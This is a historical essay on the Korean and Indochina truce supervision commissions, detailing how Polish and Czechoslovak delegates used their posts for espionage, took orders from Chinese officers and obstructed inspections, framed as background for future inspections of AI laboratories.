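# Truce commission delegations in Korea and Indochina as intelligence channels, and what they imply for AI inspections

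## What were the Korean and Vietnamese truce commissions, and whom did their delegates serve?

An armistice stopped the Korean War on 27 July 1953. A year later, ceasefire agreements at Geneva stopped the war between France and the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement for Vietnamese independence. Each settlement created an international commission to watch for new troops and weapons. Korea got the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC), with delegations from Switzerland, Sweden, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Vietnam got the International Commission for Supervision and Control (ICSC or ICC), with India in the chair and Canada and Poland as members. Members of both commissions could observe, ask questions, write reports and vote, but neither commission could punish a violation.

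Both commissions also put officers from one Cold War bloc into ports and airfields that the other bloc controlled, with legal protection and a way to communicate with their governments. How the delegates used this access is relevant to AI inspections, because an international agreement on AI might send inspectors into laboratories and data centres full of commercial and military secrets.

### The Korean commission

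During the Korean armistice talks, the United Nations Command, the American-led force that fought for South Korea, wanted each side to inspect the other without restriction. The northern side resisted, as Zala, Steiner and Bär (2023) recount in *Die Schweiz und die NNSC*, an edition of Swiss diplomatic documents. On 3 December 1951 it proposed the alternative that led to the commission, in which countries that had stayed out of the war would inspect, and only at agreed points of entry. The southern side nominated Sweden, Norway and Switzerland, and the northern side nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The Command would not accept the Soviet Union as a neutral, so in May 1952 the negotiators cut the list to two countries a side, dropping Norway and the Soviet Union.

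The armistice, reproduced by the University of Southern California as *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953), defines a neutral nation only as one whose combat forces had not taken part in the war. Poland qualified, although it had backed North Korea with propaganda and material aid, as the Polish historian Marek Hańderek points out in *PRL na straży pokoju w Korei*. The Swiss were uneasy about being called neutral. Max Petitpierre, the foreign minister, told the Swiss cabinet in August 1952 that they would be the neutrals of a belligerent party. In April 1953 his ministry sent Washington a memorandum insisting that Switzerland would act for both sides and not as the agent of the side that had nominated it.

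The commission had to monitor the soldiers and weapons entering Korea. Under paragraph 13(c) of the armistice, each side could bring in soldiers only as one-for-one replacements, up to 35,000 a month. Under paragraph 13(d), each side could bring in combat aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition only to replace what it had lost or used up, piece for piece, with the same type and effectiveness. Soldiers and equipment had to pass through ten ports of entry, several of which were rail or air hubs rather than seaports: Inchon, Taegu, Pusan, Kangnung and Kunsan in the South, and Sinuiju, Chongjin, Hungnam, Manpo and Sinanju in the North.

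One inspection team was stationed at each port of entry. Ten mobile teams waited near the commission's headquarters at Panmunjom, on the line between the two armies, ready to investigate violations reported elsewhere. Every team had at least four officers, half from the two countries nominated by one side and half from the two nominated by the other. The teams reported to the commission, which passed their findings to the Military Armistice Commission, a separate body in which five officers from each side met face to face.

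The commission had four members and a rotating presidency, so deadlock was likely. According to Zala and colleagues, the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations voted together, so a Swiss abstention decided the vote in the North's favor, and the Swiss repeatedly sided with Sweden to restore the balance. This pushed the Swiss into acting as an advocate for one party, whatever they had written to Washington.

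### The commissions in Indochina

The Geneva conference of 1954 produced separate ceasefires for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, each with its own commission made up of the same three members. Vietnam was the hardest case. French and Viet Minh commanders signed its ceasefire, but the United States and the French-backed State of Vietnam (later South Vietnam) did not. Brendan Kelly stresses this weakness in the introduction to *Supervising a Peace that Never Was*, by Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert (2023), a collection of Canadian diplomats' recollections.

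For Indochina, the conference openly sought one Western member, one communist member and one from outside the blocs. Legion Magazine's *The peacemakers* names Belgium as the first Western candidate, but the Chinese and the Vietnamese objected to a colonial power, and the invitation went to Canada, which had not expected it. Kelly reports that the Canadian foreign service had 267 officers, few of whom had ever been to Asia, and that a diplomat in Paris had to urgently find a good map of Indochina and send it home.

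The Vietnamese rules followed the Korean pattern closely. The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954, in "The World and Japan" Database) banned reinforcements but allowed each party to rotate up to 15,500 troops a quarter, man for man, and to replace worn-out arms piece for piece. The parties had to announce arrivals and departures at least two days ahead and route them through fourteen entry points, seven on each side of the demarcation line. The commission kept a fixed team at each entry point. Its mobile teams could move freely along the land and sea frontiers, the demarcation line and the demilitarised zone, but needed the consent of the local military command to go anywhere else.

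Voting worked differently than in Korea. A majority could adopt most recommendations, which gave India great weight whenever Canada and Poland disagreed. But the three members had to be unanimous on violations that might restart the war, namely one army refusing to regroup as agreed or entering the other's zone. Kelly describes unanimity as the rule for all major decisions. The agreement is narrower, but it did require unanimity on the questions where the blocs were least likely to agree.

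### National delegates and international civil servants

Governments, not individuals, held the seats on both commissions. This made the commissions useful for intelligence and distinguished their delegates from international civil servants. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and obliges member states not to try to influence them. A Polish or Canadian UN official answers to the organisation, is paid by it and reports through its chain of command.

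Paragraph 40 of the Korean armistice made the inspection teams answerable only to the commission and subject only to its direction. But the armistice also had the commission's four member countries appoint the commissioners and supply their staff, including the secretariat, and it allowed all of them to come from the armed forces. An officer on a team therefore served both the commission and a home government, and only the government controlled the officer's career.

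The delegates' home governments set their pay, gave them orders and could bring them home. Swiss government departments worked out salaries and insurance for their delegation in October 1952, nine months before the armistice. In May 1954, during the Geneva conference, Petitpierre told the head of the Swiss delegation to consult Bern on anything beyond routine. Lester Pearson, then Canada's foreign minister, instructed his delegation in 1954 to work with "objectivity, impartiality and fairness", but this was still a government order that the government could revise. Hańderek relates that after a Polish interpreter defected to the Americans in September 1953, the Polish government looked more closely at the others and removed several from their posts.

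Other governments understood that the decisions were made in the delegates' capitals. When the future of the Korean inspection teams was in dispute, a January memorandum (Department of State, 1956) recorded talks between the Swiss and Swedes and the Czechs and Poles in Prague and Warsaw as well as at Panmunjom. In June the Department of State had its embassies in Bern and Stockholm tell the Swiss and Swedish governments directly what the United Nations Command would continue to report to the commission.

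A delegation's communications mattered as much as its instructions, because it could say little in confidence over its hosts' telephones. The armistice let the commission rely on the two armies for drivers, interpreters and signals staff. Sweden and Switzerland did so, and at first sent only 75 and 96 people respectively. Poland and Czechoslovakia sent about 300 each, which Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, attributes to their wish to run their own supplies and communications. By February 1956 the Swiss had their own radio link from their camp at Panmunjom to a station at Bülach, near Zurich, where reservists on refresher courses took turns operating the radio.

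The arrangement has outlived the Cold War. The Swiss Armed Forces' biographical sheet *Major General Ivo Burgener* (2024) shows the head of the Swiss delegation reporting to the foreign ministry on political matters and to the army's operations command on military ones. Mail to the general at Panmunjom goes through the foreign ministry's courier section in Bern.

Delegates with these links were entitled to information that a general staff would normally have to work hard to learn about an opposing army. Both sides in Korea had to give the commission a daily count of soldiers arriving and leaving through each port, and a report on every incoming shipment of weapons, including what had happened to the items it replaced. The Vietnamese agreement had much the same requirements. The delegates received all this in written reports, if the parties reported honestly, and could then go to the docks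 to check. In Korea, paragraph 13(j) of the armistice guaranteed them privileges equivalent to those of diplomats.

The drafters saw at least part of the danger. Paragraph 42(c) let the inspection teams in Korea examine weapons closely enough to confirm that no reinforcements were coming in, but gave them no right to study the secret design or characteristics of any aircraft, vehicle, weapon or munition. This was an early, basic form of what arms controllers now call managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The paragraph did not restrict where inspectors' notes went afterwards.

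### Reporting, sharing, spying and carrying messages

People who accuse the commissions of spying tend to conflate four activities that differ in who receives the information and whether anyone hides anything.

Ordinary diplomatic reporting means telling one's own government what one has seen and how the politics stand. Von Graffenried, who headed the Swiss delegation from August 1955 to early February 1956, wrote an end-of-mission report of the kind any embassy writes. It described how South Korea was pressing the United States to abolish the commission and attacking its Polish and Czechoslovak members, according to the summary published by Dodis, the research centre that edits Switzerland's diplomatic documents. His successor, Fritz Real, whose final report Dodis published as *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (2023), thought the delegation's work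 was largely political, diplomatic and administrative.

Reporting to allies means passing the same material to a friendly government. It need not involve secret collection, and neither agreement expressly prohibited it, but it can compromise supervision more than reporting home does, because the ally may be the party under inspection. Under Polish guidelines from 1987, which Hańderek quotes, the mission in Korea was to keep close working contact with the North Korean army's staff at Kaesong and to help draft proposals as favourable as possible to North Korea. The quoted passage does not mention handing over documents, but it is hard to see how a delegation could help one party plan its position without telling it what the other delegations were saying.

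Espionage under cover adds concealment to ordinary reporting. The officer holds an official post on the commission but really works for someone else, and collects information the commission does not need. Poland, for example, placed military intelligence officers on its teams in South Korean ports to gather information about American forces. Outsiders cannot always tell such espionage from ordinary reporting, because an attentive officer on a pier sees the same ships whoever employs him. A host state that suspects one member of a team has little way of clearing the rest.

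Carrying messages is different again, because the information passes between adversaries and at least one of them wants it to. Zala and colleagues describe how, after North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, the Polish and Czechoslovak commissioners used their connection to the senior North Korean officer at Panmunjom to try to mediate with the United States. The armistice did not give the commission this task. The two men could try it because they had a standing reason to be at Panmunjom and because North Korea regarded them as friends, though the same partiality made them poor inspectors.

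One person could do several of these things in a week, and a go-between who delivers a message normally reports home on how the other side took it. Kelly writes that Canada stayed in Vietnam long after supervision had failed partly because commission membership let Ottawa observe the most dangerous international problem of the 1960s.

### The archives

Most of what historians know about the delegations comes from the member countries' own files, which have opened unevenly. Switzerland's are the easiest to consult. The 2023 edition prints seventy documents, and the Dodis database has about 250 on the Korean commission, with archive references for each. Canada's foreign ministry files are at Library and Archives Canada, where Kelly and other historians have used them. The United States has published many of its cables on both commissions, including the telegram of June 1956, once classified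 Secret.

The Polish and Czech files opened because the governments that wrote them fell. Historians can read internal Polish instructions and trace which officers worked for military intelligence, and a public archive in Prague has held the records of the Czechoslovak security services since 2008. The intelligence services of the Western members and their allies have not been opened up in the same way, and they still withhold much of their operational material. The evidence for espionage under cover therefore mainly concerns the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations, and some of that imbalance may reflect which archives opened as well as who spied.

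The record is much poorer on the Asian side. India has released its foreign ministry files late and only in part. China opened some diplomatic papers in the 2000s and later withdrew most of them, and Vietnam gives outsiders little access to its party, army and foreign ministry archives. North Korea keeps its archives closed, so historians know about the Polish mission's dealings with the staff at Kaesong almost entirely from Polish sources.

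## What did inspectors in Korea collect for their own side?

Poland sent more than a thousand people to the Korean commission during the Cold War, most of them soldiers, and nearly a hundred of them worked for military intelligence, according to Hańderek's history of the Polish mission. In a later article, *The activities of Polish military intelligence* (2025), he uses Polish and American files to argue that espionage under the commission's cover had a real effect on the peninsula's politics and military situation between summer 1953 and late spring 1956.

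The Polish delegation shrank from about 300 people in each of its first two rotations to fewer than ten from the 1960s on. The count of nearly a hundred intelligence officers covers the whole Cold War, so they were not all at the southern ports in 1954. But there were five of those ports, and a standard team included two communist officers, so a handful of trained men could have covered every port.

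The officers belonged to Directorate II of the Polish General Staff, the country's military intelligence service. During the Korean War, its chief and the heads of its main departments came from the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, according to Hańderek's article on the Polish military attachés of those years, *Pozyskiwanie danych wywiadowczych o wojskach zachodnich przez oficerów attachatu wojskowego komunistycznej Polski* (2024). Hańderek doubts that the Poles in wartime North Korea found anything that the Soviet advisers there did not already have. But Polish officers could also live in southern ports such as Pusan, which Soviet officers could not do because the United Nations Command had refused to accept the Soviet Union as a neutral. Moscow probably saw some of what the Poles collected there, though that is an inference from who ran the directorate.

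### Port duty

Western security services watched communist embassies closely in the early 1950s. The historian Sławomir Cenckiewicz, whom Hańderek cites, thinks Polish military intelligence could do almost nothing abroad at the time, except in the Korean War and on the commission that followed it. The armistice let Polish officers live legally beside the docks and runways where American troops and weapons had to arrive.

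Hańderek writes that they used it mainly to find out where the American forces in South Korea were stationed and how they were armed. Some of this was in the reports that the United Nations Command had to give the commission. But those reports covered arrivals and departures, so an officer who wanted to know which units were camped around a port, or what was in their vehicle parks, had to look around and talk to people.

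The historian Prokop Tomek notes in the conference volume *Korean Security and the 65 Year Search for Peace* (Hays and Polišenská, eds., 2018) that Czechoslovak inspectors had normal daily contact with American soldiers and could visit American bases, while newspapers at home were full of anti-American propaganda. František Bureš, the general who led the first Czechoslovak delegation, shopped so heavily in American military stores that the Communist Party's political bureau took up his case and he lost his command.

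In April 1955 the Swiss government told its parliament that the communist delegates, from Poland and Czechoslovakia, had pressed for wider and stricter inspection in the South, some of it beyond what the armistice provided for. The Swiss and Swedes had agreed for the sake of thoroughness. Either spying or conscientious inspection would explain the request.

### What Warsaw wanted, and what it thought of the results

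Directorate II's lists of questions for its men survive from the two years before the commission existed. From 1951 the directorate had a military attaché in Beijing, accredited to both China and North Korea, who was to obtain captured American documents and equipment from the Chinese and the Koreans. The attachés did not sit on the commission, but they worked for the same directorate against the same army, and the last of the wartime attachés, Colonel Paweł Monat, stayed on after the truce. Their instructions are therefore a fair guide to what an officer in Pusan would have looked for.

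The first attaché, Włodzimierz Sasim, left Poland with a list of 33 topics, 29 of them about the American army. After his first shipment, the directorate asked for data on napalm and for more on amphibious landings, American jet fighter tactics and equipment introduced after the Second World War, such as the Patton tank. Sasim died in September 1951 when an American fighter strafed his car, but about 400 kilograms of captured weapons and radios from his last trip reached Poland by sea. Monat sent two jars of napalm by official mail in November 1952.

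The specialists in Warsaw who assessed the material were hard to please. They valued a technical manual on optical sights for what it revealed about American infrared devices, and they liked two American radio sets. But in April 1953, a review of Monat's first year found that most of the field manuals were out of date and that the statements of American prisoners amounted to a history of the US army and air force. Some of the material was in Chinese or Korean, and nobody in Warsaw could use it. The reviewers concluded that Monat had not carried out most of his tasks.

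The truce made Monat's work as an attaché safer, but he lost his main source of intelligence because the Chinese and North Koreans stopped capturing prisoners and equipment. The truce also placed Polish officers at ports where they could see current American equipment for themselves, so in theory they should have done better than Monat.

It is harder to say whether they did. Hańderek's case for a real effect concerns politics and the military balance, and espionage can damage relations without producing useful reports. Many of the Poles were poorly equipped for the work. They were weak in foreign languages, especially English, the commission's working language, and in later years a rotation often had only one member who spoke it. Lieutenant Colonel Mieczysław Piotrowski, who led a team at a northern port in the first rotation, turned up drunk for an inspection in front of the other delegations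 and the Chinese and Korean liaison officers. The intelligence officers may have been better recruits, but they worked in the same small teams and needed the same interpreters.

It is also less clear how their reports reached Warsaw than how the attachés' reports did. Monat used enciphered telegrams and the diplomatic bag from Beijing. The inspectors' reports could have gone through the Polish delegation's own communications or through the office that the attaché began setting up in Pyongyang after the war.

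Port inspections ended in June 1956, and the Poles could no longer observe most of the South, but Directorate II kept sending people. According to Hańderek, it considered Panmunjom useful training for young intelligence officers, who met American, Swedish and Swiss officers there every week and could pick out candidates to recruit later in a more convenient place. In a few cases they did not wait. In the late 1970s Colonel Jerzy Mrówczyński, the Polish delegation's analyst, treated his Swiss counterpart as an "operational contact". That label reflects the Polish view of the relationship and does not establish that the Swiss officer knew about it or disclosed anything he shouldn't have.

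### People who might talk

Contact with the other side helped the Poles collect information, but it also gave their own people a chance to defect. Jan Hajdukiewicz, a 28-year-old English interpreter from Łódź, was not a party member and had joined the first rotation only because he spoke English. During the journey to Korea, he decided to defect. In early September 1953, at the end of an inspection in the South, he was due to fly back to the Polish camp with another officer. At the airfield, he instead walked up to an American officer and asked for asylum. The American had no authority to promise it, but said the matter would be settled and drove him to see his own superiors.

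The heads of the Polish mission accused the Americans of kidnapping Hajdukiewicz and demanded him back. The next day the Americans presented him to the press in Seoul, where he explained why he had fled. They then took him to Okinawa and on to the United States. The Polish delegation subsequently purged interpreters, including at least one woman for reasons that had little to do with politics. Her superiors complained that she was too quick to form erotic relationships.

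Another Pole talked much later about a different commission, the Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission. The armistice negotiators had set it up to deal with prisoners of war who refused to go home. India chaired it, and the four countries of the supervisory commission each sent a delegation of about fifty people. Officers from a prisoner's own army were to explain why he should return, and he would then choose. The procedure covered more than 22,500 prisoners from the Chinese and North Korean armies and about 350 from the other side.

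Every intelligence service involved was interested in the prisoners. Milada Polišenská, who has worked through the Czech foreign ministry's papers on the repatriation commission, describes how the Chinese and North Koreans first demanded the names of enemy agents who they believed controlled the camps in the South, and then complete lists of the prisoners. The Indian chairman, General Thimayya, refused. Directorate II had already asked Monat in August 1952 to find out whether it could recruit captured Americans of Polish descent, and the head of Chinese military intelligence later told him that China held 49 of them. The Chinese were in no hurry, and the two sides began exchanging prisoners in April 1953. Hańderek is fairly certain that the Poles never tried to recruit any.

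The repatriation commission did serve as intelligence cover. Hańderek, in *North Korea Revelations from the Polish Archives*, names Władysław Tykociński as one of the officers involved. Tykociński later had a long career as a Polish diplomat, fled to the West in 1965 and testified before the US House Committee on Un-American Activities on 6 April 1966. The hearing, published as *Testimony of Wladyslaw Tykocinski* (1966), was chiefly about communist intelligence in Europe, but he also recalled some of the work in Korea. As a defector testifying before that committee, he had good reason to make his story as useful as possible. Hańderek's work in the Polish archives is therefore better evidence of the practice, though Tykociński gave an insider's account while those archives were still closed.

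The man who caused the most alarm was a Czechoslovak lieutenant colonel named Vajda, who never defected. In the autumn of 1953, distraught at news of his fiancée, he tried to kill himself, and American doctors gave him emergency treatment. His own delegation was terrified that he would change sides, because he knew about the secret meetings. The Chinese recommended moving him even if the journey killed him, or "preventing him to talk by other means". Tomáš Smetánka, a former Czech ambassador to South Korea, found the report in the foreign ministry archive in Prague and tells the story in Hays and Polišenská's volume.

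### Orders from the Chinese command

Between August 1953 and June 1954, the Polish and Czechoslovak delegates met Chinese and North Korean officers in secret about a hundred times, roughly twice a week. Smetánka found records of about fifty of these meetings. Typically, a Chinese officer opened with the Chinese command's view and told the delegates what line to take in the commission the next day. A few questions might follow.

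The meetings about Uiju, an airfield in North Korea, are the best example. On 12 October 1953 the American side asked for a mobile team to inspect it. The Chinese officer, whose name the minutes give as Bi Ti Lun, told the delegates that they should dispute the need for an inspection and hold up the team's departure without giving the other side grounds to complain of delay. His people would get the airfield ready in the meantime. The team arrived on the afternoon of 14 October, and the inspection evidently went badly for the North. At the next meeting the Czechoslovak delegate, who belonged to the body that was supposed to be inspecting the airfield, scolded the Chinese for wasting more than 46 hours, and Bi thanked him for the criticism. The delegate said they could have emptied the place and left only the bombed-out aircraft and a couple of people to show the inspectors round.

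This was the most harmful form of reporting to allies, and it required no stealing. In their meetings with the Chinese, the delegates told the North what the commission was about to do and how the Swiss and Swedes were likely to argue, and they helped plan the response. These meetings stopped inspectors from counting things in the North. Polish espionage in Pusan may have given away some American secrets, but it did not interfere with the counting of American tanks.

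Colonel Paul Wakker of the Swiss delegation reported that teams had to give two hours' notice before checking a railway station in the North, and that they usually found no military goods. On the few occasions when they did find something, the Poles and Czechoslovaks blocked proposals to open it, citing the stationmaster's word that the packages contained nothing military. Hańderek argues that this obstruction let North Korea bring in new weapons quickly, including Soviet MiG fighters, and so encouraged the South to want the same.

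The Chinese gave the delegates their reasons frankly in February 1954. They said the North was building defence-related factories with plant from the Soviet bloc, and that the speed and scale of the work were a state secret. South Korea imported consumer goods, so it could show its papers without exposing secrets of that kind. The Polish delegate concluded that the inspection teams had been too eager in the South, since any access they won at Pusan let the other side demand equal access at Sinuiju in the North. That remark suggests that nobody had properly thought through the conflict between collecting intelligence in the South and protecting secrets in the North.

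By 1 March the minutes described the commission as a "fighting instrument against the enemy". Six weeks later Sweden and Switzerland sent memoranda warning that they might pull out, and the orders changed at the next meeting. The delegates were now to give no pretext for complaint and not to obstruct inspections. In August Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, summoned the generals to Beijing and told them to keep the commission busy, to get on better with the Swiss and Swedes and to make their life in the North less boring. If the commission had to collapse, he wanted the Americans to take the blame. In September the four delegations agreed on a joint report for the first time.

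Smetánka concludes that the two delegations were under Chinese command in that first year. The records he used are incomplete, but they are secret minutes that the participants wrote for their own superiors, and the participants had little apparent reason to invent their own subordination. The delegates sometimes objected. General Hečko, who took over the Czechoslovak delegation in 1954, told a Chinese deputy foreign minister in Beijing that friendship had led to a "totally uncritical attitude" towards whatever the Chinese and Koreans did.

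The North Koreans gave little in return. They did not tell the delegations about an outbreak of plague in the autumn of 1958, and they hid illegal minefields in the demilitarised zone, one of which badly wounded a Pole. *Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission and Repatriation Commission*, an essay from the Korea and the Eastern Bloc Institute, cites internal Czechoslovak reports of false information and poor cooperation from the hosts. As China and the Soviet Union fell out in the 1960s, the Czechoslovaks became more valuable to Moscow, and the head of their delegation kept in close touch with the Soviet embassy in Pyongyang. The delegation also wrote regular reports for Prague on South Korea's army, economy and politics, as an embassy would. According to Tomek, a directive of June 1974 gave it an intelligence function alongside its official one. There is no count of Czechoslovak intelligence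 officers comparable to the Polish one, and even the total number of Czechoslovaks who served is uncertain. Tomek puts it at about a thousand, and the institute's essay at about six hundred.

### The Swiss and the Swedes

The Swiss and Swedish delegations also reported home, and much of what they wrote was about their communist colleagues. Wakker's account of the empty railway stations is one example. Another is the Swiss government's April 1955 report to parliament, which said that the Poles and Czechoslovaks refused every time the Swiss and Swedes tried to bring inspection in the North up to the southern standard.

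Some of this certainly reached Washington, because the Swiss and Swedish governments sent it there, but none of that material was secret and most of it went to both sides. The two governments sent their memoranda of April 1954 to both Washington and Beijing. On 4 May the Swiss and Swedish commissioners wrote about the "non-cooperation" of their colleagues to the Military Armistice Commission, which included officers of both armies. The report of 1955 appeared in the Swiss federal gazette, which anyone could read.

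It is an open question whether confidential reports went the same way, but there are grounds for suspicion. Zala and colleagues write that Switzerland in practice became part of the Western order after 1945 while insisting on its neutrality, and that the United States pressed it hard after 1949 to join the sanctions against the Soviet bloc. The two delegations also lived among Americans and used the Command's signals staff and helicopters, so the Americans could easily have picked up information over dinner or listened in on messages. None of this proves that they did, and answering the question would require comparing the delegations' reports with American intelligence files, which are much harder to access than the papers of Directorate II.

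Most of the accusations against the Swiss and Swedes in the Czech papers are of bias. Ladislav Šimovič, the Czechoslovak chairman on the repatriation commission, wrote to Prague accusing them of passing off a network of agents and terrorists in the prison camps as the prisoners' elected spokesmen. Polišenská wonders whether he was trying to impress his ministry. In recent scholarship, the Czech author Alex Švamberk made a milder version of the charge, writing in 2013 that the Swiss and Swedes stood up for the Americans much as the Czechoslovaks and Poles stood up for the North.

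Smetánka rejects this claim outright, citing the Czech minutes. The minutes can prove what the Czechoslovaks did with the Chinese, but they do not quite settle the question because they cannot prove what the Swiss did with the Americans. A better argument is that the Swiss and Swedes agreed to intrusive inspections of American ports at the request of the communist members. Delegates who took orders from the United Nations Command would hardly have helped Polish officers see more of Pusan. The Swiss government had an interest in reporting this cooperation, but the Polish delegate's private complaint about overeager teams in the South supports its account.

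### The request of 1989

The Poles did not automatically share what they collected with North Korea. In the spring of 1953, North Korean officers asked Monat for details of Western forces in Europe, and the directorate refused. The Polish Army General Staff's *Memorandum on the Korean Efforts to Establish Cooperation* (1978) records three more attempts in the 1970s. From 1970 the Poles sent a few reports made up of press material and attachés' notes, after removing anything that had come from Warsaw Pact partners. In return they received propaganda brochures based on Mao Zedong's slogans, and they let the exchange lapse in 1972. When the Koreans asked again in 1975, a Polish colonel said that his service had no material on American troops in South Korea. This may have been a polite refusal, or it may have been true, since the last Polish inspector had left the southern ports nearly twenty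 years earlier.

At the end of May 1989 General Roman Misztal, the head of Directorate II, went to Pyongyang for the first meeting between Poland's and North Korea's military intelligence chiefs. His host, Kim Tae-sik, asked him privately whether Polish officers at Panmunjom, who still visited the South occasionally, could do some tasks there for North Korea. In *Report from Roman Misztal to Citizen General*, Misztal (1989) gives Kim's examples as photographing air defence sites and buying military newspapers and publications. At Panmunjom a North Korean general asked Misztal to lengthen the Poles' tours to two or three years so that both sides could get to know each other better.

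Misztal stalled, telling Kim that the officers at Panmunjom answered to the Polish foreign ministry and that he would have to study the idea. Back in Warsaw, however, he proposed that his superiors consider it, on condition that all such work went through the Polish military attaché in Pyongyang.

Hańderek reports in *Cooperation between the North Korean and Polish Security Apparatuses in the 1980s* that Misztal came away believing the North Koreans had made no such offer to any other allied service. Misztal had consulted other services, including the head of the GRU, but they might not have told him. Kim's request also suggests that Polish officers had not routinely been photographing South Korean defences for Pyongyang in earlier years, since he would then have had no need to ask.

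General Józef Użycki, the chief of the Polish General Staff, rejected this proposal as "dangerous" in a handwritten note on the report, but accepted Misztal's others, which included showing the Koreans signals intelligence equipment they might buy. He gave no reason for the rejection. Poland opened diplomatic relations with South Korea that November, and a Polish truce observer caught photographing a missile battery would have been very hard to explain in Seoul.

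## How did charges of spying help to close the Korean inspection sites?

South Korea had never accepted the armistice that put Polish and Czechoslovak officers in its ports. Its president, Syngman Rhee, had wanted to keep fighting until the North lost, and his government did not sign. According to the minutes published as the United Nations' *The korean question* (1955), South Korea's delegate to the UN was still complaining in November 1955 that the other governments on the southern side had drafted the text and shown it to Seoul only an hour before the enemy saw it. Rhee could not easily restart the war without American supplies, but the inspection teams lived in South Korean towns, where crowds could easily reach them.

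### Attacks and warnings in 1954

Hańderek recounts that the violence began on 31 March 1954, eight months after the truce, when several demonstrators in Pusan fired pistols at members of the Czechoslovak delegation. The next day a crowd at Kunsan threw stones at the barracks where the Poles lived, and grenades went off nearby during the night.

A second round began on 30 July 1954, when General Won Yong Duk, the head of South Korea's military police, issued a press release threatening action against the commission unless the Poles and Czechoslovaks left South Korea immediately. Rhee was in Washington at the time, discussing the commission with John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state. Three incidents followed within two days, and the American commander in Korea blamed them on Won's statement in *The Commanding General, United States Eighth Army (Taylor)* (1954). About 200 people tried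 to cross the causeway to Wolmi Island, where the Inchon team lived, and American military police turned them back. Someone fired four shots into the team's mess hall at Pusan. At Kunsan someone threw three bombs made from beer cans into the compound, and one exploded. Nobody was hurt.

The American embassy formally protested on 5 August. South Korea's prime minister replied that Won's statement might have influenced the attackers, though he did not think anyone could show a direct connection, and he promised no more violence. Two days later the foreign minister wrote that Rhee had instructed Won not to carry out the threat for the time being. Both replies are in Strom (1954), *The Chargé in Korea (Strom) to the Department of State*. They show that Rhee could suspend or renew the threat, but they do not prove that the government organised the attacks.

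He renewed it in the autumn. In November Won wrote to the Polish and Czechoslovak members, warning them to leave the country peacefully within a week. They stayed, and on 22 December he announced that the time for "repeated advice and warnings" had ended.

Seoul alleged espionage but offered little evidence. On 7 January 1955 its ambassador told Dulles that some of the Poles and Czechs were really Russians, who had boldly taken photographs and even handed out leaflets. He gave no names. In August 1955 the government again claimed that there were Russians on the commission, this time saying that high-ranking officers had infiltrated it, according to *Appeal by Rhee*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. The Polish archives support the accusation of spying, but the spies Hańderek describes were Polish officers working for Polish military intelligence. The South Koreans seem to have been right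 that there were spies but to have known little about who they were.

The Americans took the charge seriously enough to act on it. By the end of 1954 the United Nations Command had isolated the Czechs and Poles to prevent espionage. Dulles (1954) wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Korea* that this "ought make situation bearable short while longer". At the January meeting, an American official told the South Korean ambassador that the Czechs and Poles were under "virtual house arrest", which had reduced their potential for espionage, if not eliminated it.

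### What the inspectors could see without spying

House arrest could keep an officer away from camps and bars, but he could still learn what the armistice entitled him to know. At the height of the dispute, Time wrote in *The Mess in Korea* that, apart from any real spying, the Poles and Czechs were gathering useful information by "legal, above-board snooping" around the docks and airfields.

They hardly needed to spy to get the basic numbers. In the first year of the armistice, the Command gave the commission 370 reports on personnel, covering about 287,000 arrivals and 362,000 departures, so anyone who read them could work out that the Command had shrunk by about 75,000 people. The Swiss and Swedes told the Military Armistice Commission in May 1954 that the Command "threw itself open to full control" and gave the teams all its documents on incoming and outgoing equipment. A Polish officer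 could read the documents, watch the unloading and report both to Warsaw without breaking any rule.

In the same year the northern side submitted 42 personnel reports, covering about 12,000 arrivals and 31,000 departures. It filed nothing on equipment until October 1953, and its first report of an incoming shipment, in February 1954, was for a single anti-aircraft gun. It never reported the movement of a combat aircraft. The American delegate read out these figures in the United Nations debate. He was arguing a case, but the Swiss and Swedish members also reported that the northern armies submitted no documents beyond advance notices.

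The best-documented test came in February 1955. The American delegate said that aerial photographs from the day of the armistice showed all of North Korea's airfields out of action, but that within months American radar was tracking more and more jets flying from northern bases. On 21 February the Command asked for three teams to inspect airfields in six areas. The Polish and Czechoslovak members stalled for a week, during which, according to radar evidence, the North flew most of its MiG fighters out of those areas. When one team arrived, its hosts let the inspectors come within fifteen metres of only three aircraft, and refused to show them flight records or let them look around the edges of the airfields. The Swiss and Swedes concluded that they could not judge whether the charge was true.

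The Polish delegate, Juliusz Katz-Suchy, drew the opposite conclusion. He told the UN that the teams had found that the ten aircraft on the airfield had not entered North Korea since the armistice, and that the North was entitled to refuse details the armistice did not require. The Swiss and Swedish verdict is more credible, because an inspector who cannot see the flight records has no good way of knowing when an aircraft arrived. It also fits the secret Czechoslovak minutes of 1953 and 1954, in which Chinese officers told the delegates how to delay an inspection at Uiju.

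Access was therefore much more useful to the communists than to the Command. The Poles and Czechoslovaks had no other lawful way to watch American ships unload at Pusan. In the North, the Swiss and Swedes could tell the Americans little about aircraft that they did not already know from radar. Even if Poland had sent no intelligence officers, the Command would still have given its opponents a detailed view of its forces and received almost nothing in return. At a National Security Council meeting on 3 February 1955, President Eisenhower asked why the teams in the South did not get the same treatment that the communists gave the teams in the North.

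To some extent, the Americans were already limiting what inspectors could see. Katz-Suchy complained that inspectors in the South had to view airfields from blacked-out helicopters, looking out of a door several hundred feet up. The Americans said that the helicopters protected the teams from hostile South Koreans and that nobody had interfered with inspections. Both accounts may be partly true, and inspectors saw less whether the measures were meant to stop spying or to protect them from crowds. The department's legal adviser had told the military in February that the Command could not cancel the armistice provisions on its own authority, but that it had some latitude over the transport it offered inspectors and how quickly it met their requests.

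### The demonstrations of 1955

In August 1955 the South Korean government demanded that all five teams leave the country by midnight on the 13th. *Disturbances in Korea* (Papers Past, 1955) reports that crowds gathered at Inchon, Pusan, Taegu, Kunsan and Kangnung. At Inchon they blocked the causeway, so the Americans supplied the team on Wolmi Island by boat. Angry crowds also filled the streets of Seoul. *Korean Rioting*, a set of newsreel notes, describes boats circling the island and American soldiers using fire hoses on people who tried to break into the compounds. It also repeats the official accusation that the Czechs and Poles were spying for the communists.

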